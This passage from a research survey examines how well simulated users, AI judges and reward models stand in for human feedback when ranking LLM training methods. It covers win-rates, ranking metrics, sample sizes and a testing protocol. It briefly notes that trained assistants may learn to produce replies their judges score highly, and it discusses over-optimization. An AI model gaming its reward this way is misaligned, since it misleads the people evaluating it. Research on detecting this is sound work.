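| Starting model | 68.5 | 60.9 | 50 |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 51 |
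| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58 |

In simulations with the role-playing user, the two trained assistants looked equally good and far better than the starting model. People saw almost no difference between the starting model and the assistant trained with the role-playing user, and preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user to both. Simulations with the fine-tuned user ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did, but also showed a 12-point improvement for the assistant trained with the role-playing user that people did not notice. The simulated users may not be the only cause of these mismatches, since the same two judges had supplied the reward during training and the assistants may have learned to produce responses those judges score highly. People also did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

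The team also made the role-playing user more varied. One version opened with a real user's first message, and another drew a persona at random, such as an impatient user. They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests on which AI judges assess responses using checklists. Against the starting model, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing user won 55% of comparisons, the one with real opening messages 60%, the one with personas 61% and the one with the fine-tuned user 68%. Variety therefore helped, but training the simulated user on real data helped more. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real opening messages 51% of the time, which is within the uncertainty of an even split.

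Larger fine-tuned user models produced better assistants, and the win-rate rose to 75% with a user of 32 billion parameters. Larger role-playing models did not produce clearly better ones. The four fine-tuned models tested on tau-bench, however, did poorly. Playing a customer in tau-bench requires following more detailed instructions than open-ended conversation does, and Zhou and colleagues believe the fine-tuned models could not follow them well.

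These fine-tuned simulators write messages but don't rate replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) trained simulators to do both. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The training messages came from real users in WildChat, but WildChat doesn't include users' assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations.

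The team tested the ratings on the 909 human conversations from *SimulatorArena*. The table gives their correlation with the ratings that people had given.

| Size of Gemma 3 model | Prompted to play a user | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training brought the simulated users' ratings closer to people's, mostly for the smaller models. The prompted models improved with size while the trained ones did not, and at 27 billion parameters the prompted model was slightly better than the trained one on mathematics. The correlations are lower than those Dou and colleagues reported, partly because these are for single conversations instead of averages over many. Two people often rate the same assistant differently even on the same task, which limits how closely any simulator could match a person's ratings.

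Naous and colleagues also used the ratings as the reward for training a small assistant. An AI judge found that the assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items before training, 40.5% after training with a prompted simulator's ratings, and 41.4% after training with the trained simulator's ratings. The trained simulator's ratings matched people's noticeably better than the prompted simulator's did, but by this measure they produced only a slightly better assistant.

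## How should the fidelity of a feedback simulator be judged?

Researchers have judged feedback simulators by five criteria: whether individual labels match people's, whether the labels vary as much as people's do, whether training on them fails in the same way, whether the same changes cause failures, and whether methods rank in the same order. Only the last tests ranking transfer directly, but it is also the most expensive because it requires training every method on human labels. The other four help diagnose a simulator's faults, but a simulator can pass any of them and still rank methods wrongly.

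### Why label agreement is not enough

Suppose people prefer method A to method B in a share $w$ of comparisons. A simulated annotator wrongly gives B the win in a share $a$ of all comparisons, and wrongly gives A the win in a share $b$. Then

$$\text{A's simulated win-rate} = w - a + b, \qquad \text{agreement with people} = 1 - a - b$$

A simulated annotator's agreement with people depends on its total number of errors, but its ranking of two methods, A and B, depends on how many more of those errors favour one method than the other. Suppose people prefer A 52% of the time. An annotator that agrees with them in 95% of comparisons, but always errs in B's favour, prefers A only 47% of the time and ranks B first. An annotator that reverses 35% of labels at random prefers A 50.6% of the time and, with enough labels, ranks A first. If all the errors could favour the worse method, 65% agreement,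 the level in AlpacaFarm, guarantees the right order only when people prefer the better method more than 85% of the time.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank whole systems. The 48 judges were eight reward models and 40 combinations of ten language models with four ways of asking for a judgement. Each judge scored the responses of 63 chat systems to 500 requests, and the team compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes in Chatbot Arena. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it put more than 90% of system pairs in the same order as the human votes. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which uses single pairs of responses, were not always better at ranking systems.

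The errors were concentrated on particular systems. Most judges favoured the model Athene-70B, often ranking it first. People ranked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more across systems tended to produce worse rankings (correlation -0.56). Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people had voted on a different set of requests.

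Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided the mismatch in requests by having five judges assess the same 4,000 pairs of responses, drawn from nine systems, that people had voted on. In the table, kappa measures agreement on single labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People clearly ranked one system above the other in 23 pairs of systems. The last column shows how many of those pairs were not reliably ranked in the same order using samples of up to 100 labels.

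| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Same verdict in three repeats | Pairs unresolved, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 94.2% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 84.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 86.8% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 80.7% | 16 |

The judges with higher kappa also ranked the systems better, so label agreement was somewhat informative about ranking quality. But all five kappas were low, and a kappa of 0.27 would not have been enough to predict that the judge would put only two of 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than Haiku did, though this doesn't show that their verdicts were less correct. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

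Collecting more labels from a poorly matched judge did not help within the sizes tested. Haiku and Flash-Lite, by contrast, needed only 25 labels to settle 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight of them.

Researchers without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong, so the second judge added nothing. Repeating Luna's comparisons with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. The check can expose a bad judge, but agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are right.

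### Reward-model tests and people's votes after training

A feedback simulator also supplies training labels, and one that judges finished systems well may still supply poor labels. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO nine times, each time with labels from a different reward model. For each of 8,000 requests, the chosen response was the one the reward model scored highest among 16, and the rejected response was drawn from the 16 at random by rank. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting policies and three untouched models.

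The table combines the votes with two measures of each reward model on difficult requests, taken from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The third column shows how well the reward model's ranking of 20 chat models matched people's ranking. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 before training. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

| Reward model | Label accuracy | Spearman correlation for ranking chat models | Human score of the trained policy |
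|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Skywork-Gemma-27B had the lowest label accuracy of the nine, but its ranking of the chat models was the closest to people's. A rule that always picks the longer response was right more often than Skywork-Gemma-27B, at 59.8%, but its ranking of the chat models had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's. Label accuracy can therefore be quite misleading as a measure of how well a simulator judges finished systems.

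Among the measures based on human preference data, Frick and colleagues found that label accuracy best predicted people's opinion of the trained policies, while ranking quality had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those opinions. The rank correlation with the human scores, calculated from the table, is 0.67 for label accuracy and 0.12 for ranking quality. However, much of the 0.67 comes from the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had built. Without those models, the correlation falls to about 0.30.

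Later experiments found a weaker link between label accuracy and results after training, although none of them used human votes on the trained policies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on their test predicted benchmark results well for best-of-16, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Among the 17 reward models they tried with PPO, those with test scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, unless the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on a different kind of request.

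If a more accurate annotator improves best-of-n a lot and PPO hardly at all, which one ranks higher can depend on the annotator's accuracy, even when its errors favour neither method.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how some errors can even speed up learning. In their simplest setting, reinforcement learning raises the score that the policy gives to response $y$ at a rate of

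$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy gives a mediocre response with a reward of 0.8 in 10% of cases, an excellent one with a reward of 1 in 0.1%, and bad ones with a reward of -1 otherwise. The mediocre response then gains at nearly 90 times the rate of the excellent one, and the policy can get stuck on it. An annotator that wrongly rates the mediocre response as bad would prevent this. The same error would harm best-of-n, which would lose its reason to return the mediocre response when it had drawn nothing better.

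The team trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement from training was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even when they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory.

Some judges also pick the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) tests judges that explain their verdicts, and counts a label as correct only if the explanation identifies the same decisive fault or merit as a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with the trained policies' average benchmark results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy. But the comparison covers only a few reward models, and their label accuracies are similar, which by itself makes a weak correlation for label accuracy likely.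 Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' explanations against them.

All these experiments keep the method fixed and change the source of labels. Ranking transfer depends on how methods compare under each source. AlpacaFarm's PPO result shows that a policy trained on simulated feedback can be poor even when the simulator correctly ranks the method that trained it.

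### Variance, over-optimization and failure patterns

Matching the amount of human disagreement is a weak test on its own. A simulated annotator that picks the less popular response 73% of the time would match the variance of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers but reverse their rankings.

Human-like variance doesn't seem desirable when judging finished policies. Flash-Lite never changed its verdict when Han and Kim repeated a question, and it tied for the best ranking. Gera and colleagues found that many judges are more decisive than people. Where people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often did so more than 90% of the time. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of 0.55. If imitating human noise improves a ranking, it probably does so through its effect on training.

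Over-optimization is a more relevant test because it concerns training, but checking that performance eventually falls is not enough, because the timing of the fall can decide which option looks best. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at that step, so a comparison made only then would have favored the off-the-shelf judge.

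A practical way to test the timing is to use the simulator to choose when to stop training or how many samples to draw, and then measure how much human win-rate is lost. In AlpacaFarm, choosing with the single GPT-4 prompt led to heavy sampling, which lost only 0.3 points but wasted a lot of computing.

Matched failure patterns can also mislead. In the robot experiments from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, simulators with more realistic failures ranked policies better on average, but this did not hold within the simulator VLA-Arena.

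| Change to the scene | Error in VLA-Arena's average sensitivity | Spearman correlation with the real ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.09 | 0.0 |
| Wording | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Layout | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| New objects | 0.70 | 0.5 |

VLA-Arena came closest to reproducing the real effect of changes in appearance, but its ranking of policies under those changes was uncorrelated with the real ranking. With only five policies, either result could easily be due to chance. A simulator can also get the average effect right but the effects on individual policies wrong, and only the individual effects matter for a ranking. The equivalent test for language models would lengthen answers or insert factual errors, then check whether each method's simulated and human win-rates fall by similar amounts.

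### What the MMRV adds for AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm's simulator misordered two pairs among ten systems: PPO and ChatGPT, which are 2.2 points apart with people, and the two SFT models, which are 3.6 points apart. The mean maximum rank violation is therefore

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{2 \times 0.022 + 2 \times 0.036}{10} \approx 0.012$$

The Spearman correlation of 0.98 shows that the simulator made few ranking mistakes, and the MMRV shows that those mistakes were small. The simulator could instead have swapped GPT-4 with PPO, which are 14.7 points apart under human feedback, and Davinci001 with untuned LLaMA, which are 26 points apart. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.98, but the MMRV would be 0.081, about seven times as high.

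The MMRV still ignores the size of the gap the simulator reports between two methods. The simulator put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, and the penalty would be the same if the lead had been 0.1 points. The MMRV also treats the human result as exact. The gap between PPO and ChatGPT in the human results was smaller than its uncertainty, and a second, independent round of human judgements would reverse it about one time in four.

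By Viola's formula, an MMRV of 0.012 over ten systems means that choosing the system the simulator ranks first loses at most 5.8 points. The actual loss was zero, because GPT-4 came first with both kinds of judge. Like the high correlation, this result was easy to achieve. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually validate judges on systems that differ more than the ones developers need to compare. A fairer test would report the MMRV separately for methods within a few points of each other.

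### Testing on methods that did not shape the simulator

A simulator's designers can adjust it until it gives the right answers for the methods they know about. If 22 simulators ranked nine robots at random, the best of them would typically have a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 with the real ranking. Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 versions of Habitat, though their result is probably less inflated than that, because the change that mattered fixed a known error.

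The risk in AlpacaFarm is less direct, because Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate to reproduce over-optimization rather than a ranking. But they had already observed over-optimization with human labels in three of the four preference-trained methods they later compared, so the comparison is not fully independent of the simulator's design. If someone did try four flip rates and keep the one whose ranking best matched the human ranking, they would find a perfect match 16% of the time even if each rate ranked four methods at random.

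A held-out test removes this problem. The designers tune the simulator on some methods, freeze it, record how it ranks other methods, and only then collect human results for those methods.

The split has to separate methods as well as requests. Han and Kim fixed their prompt, hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results, and used separate comparisons for development. This protects against choosing a prompt that suits particular comparisons. But the same nine systems appeared in both sets, so a designer who tuned a judge on the development set could still overfit it to those systems. Closely related methods, such as PPO with two penalty strengths, should also stay on the same side of the split.

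When there are too few methods to split into tuning and test sets, researchers can leave out one method at a time, retune the simulator on the rest and predict where the omitted method will rank. This uses the data more fully, but a designer who has already seen all the human results may be influenced by them when retuning.

### How many human comparisons a check needs

With 805 comparisons, a win-rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/805}$, or about 1.8 points. To detect a true gap of $\delta$ between two methods that each face the same reference model, the number of comparisons needed per method is roughly

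$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test detects a real gap four times out of five. If people compare the two methods directly, the factor of 2 disappears because only one win-rate is uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two methods have win-rates against a reference that are near 50% and two points apart, the better method wins about 52% of direct comparisons.

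| True gap | Against a reference, for each method | Head to head, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 10 points | 390 | 195 |

For a two-point gap, comparing the methods directly takes a quarter as many labels in total. Dubois and colleagues paid about 30 cents per comparison, so this would cost about $1,500 instead of $5,900. Their 805 comparisons per method could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. In the human results, PPO led best-of-1024 by 4.4 points and best-of-1024 led expert iteration by 5.0, so even the human ranking of these three methods was not very certain.

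If people compare every pair of methods and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, direct comparison still requires fewer human judgments when there are more methods, because each result gives indirect evidence about the other pairs. To detect a five-point gap between any two of six methods, people would need to make about 3,900 comparisons in total, versus 9,400 with a common reference.

These figures assume that each comparison is independent. Asking ten people about the same pair of responses gives less information about a method than asking one person about each of ten pairs. But testing both methods on the same requests reduces the number of comparisons needed when both methods tend to fail on the same ones.

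Collecting more labels can't compensate for training each method only once. Suppose a method's win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two methods with a true gap of 2 points will come out in the wrong order 24% of the time, even with unlimited human comparisons. Training each method five times and averaging the results lowers this to about 6%.

### Combining a few human labels with many simulated ones

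Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses human labels to correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Suppose simulated annotators label every comparison between methods A and B, and people label a random part of them. If $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ is A's simulated win-rate on all the comparisons, and $\bar s_{\text{both}}$ and $\bar h$ are its simulated and human win-rates on the part that people labelled, the estimate of A's human win-rate is

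$$\hat w = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{both}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely simulated and human labels match. Suppose A wins 53% of 1,000 comparisons under human labels, 61% of the same 1,000 under simulated labels, and 60% of all 10,000 under simulated labels. The one-point difference between the simulated win-rates suggests that the 1,000 comparisons were slightly more favourable to A than average. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate of A's human win-rate drops from 53% to 52.7%. The simulator's bias of about eight points in A's favour cancels because it affects both simulated win-rates.

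The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and simulated labels for the same comparison. With the best weight and very many simulated labels, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction $\rho^2$. If both kinds of label split evenly between the methods and agree on a fraction $q$ of comparisons, then $\rho = 2q - 1$. Agreement of 65% gives a correlation of 0.3 and saves 9% of the human labels, while 75% saves a quarter and 85% saves about half.

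At AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement, the method would therefore reduce 4,900 human comparisons to about 4,460 at best. The actual saving would be smaller, because the 65% measures agreement with the majority vote of three crowdworkers, not with a single crowdworker. Randomly flipping 25% of the simulated labels halves the correlation and cuts the saving from 9% to about 2%, so researchers should leave flips out when using this method.

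When a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can at best halve the number of true labels needed, according to Han and Kim's summary of a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt. This limit applies to a laboratory that tests its best model with a judge of similar ability.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a simulator's errors in judging policies, but not the effects of those errors on training. Measuring ranking transfer would require applying it to policies trained on human labels, with both people and simulators judging the outputs. The correction also has to be estimated from outputs of the methods being compared, since a judge may be fair to PPO and best-of-n but biased towards a third method.

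### A protocol for testing a feedback simulator

The steps below would test both whether a simulator ranks methods as people do and whether its randomness is the reason.

1. Decide which choice the simulator should inform, for which starting model and requests, and the smallest gap between methods that would matter.
2. Divide the methods into a tuning group and a held-out group before collecting human results. Put at least six in the held-out group, including some that are likely to be close, one that writes short answers and one that early simulations rank low.
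3. Build a randomized simulator and a control with no added randomness but the same preferences. For an annotator pool, the control can use the pool's majority vote on every pair, without flips. Add versions with only the pool and only the flips if the budget allows.
4. Adjust the simulators on the tuning group, using label agreement, variance, over-optimization and failure patterns to find faults. Then freeze them and record each one's predicted order and gaps for the held-out methods.
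5. Train every held-out method on human labels and on each simulator's labels, several times each. Tune the settings separately for each source of labels, with the same number of attempts.
6. Have people compare the policies trained on human labels, and have each simulator judge the policies trained on its own. Let people also judge a few policies trained in simulation, and let the simulators judge a few trained on human labels, to separate errors in training from errors in judging.
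7. Spend any extra human comparisons on pairs of methods that the randomized simulator and the control put in different orders, since the other pairs can't show which simulator is better. Calculate each simulator's overall accuracy without these extra comparisons, because the selected pairs are not typical.
8. For each simulator, report the human win-rate lost by choosing its favourite method, the MMRV and the Spearman correlation, with uncertainty that covers both requests and training runs. Credit the randomness only if the randomized simulator does better than the control on the held-out methods.
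9. Repeat a smaller version of the test when the starting model, the requests or the type of method changes.
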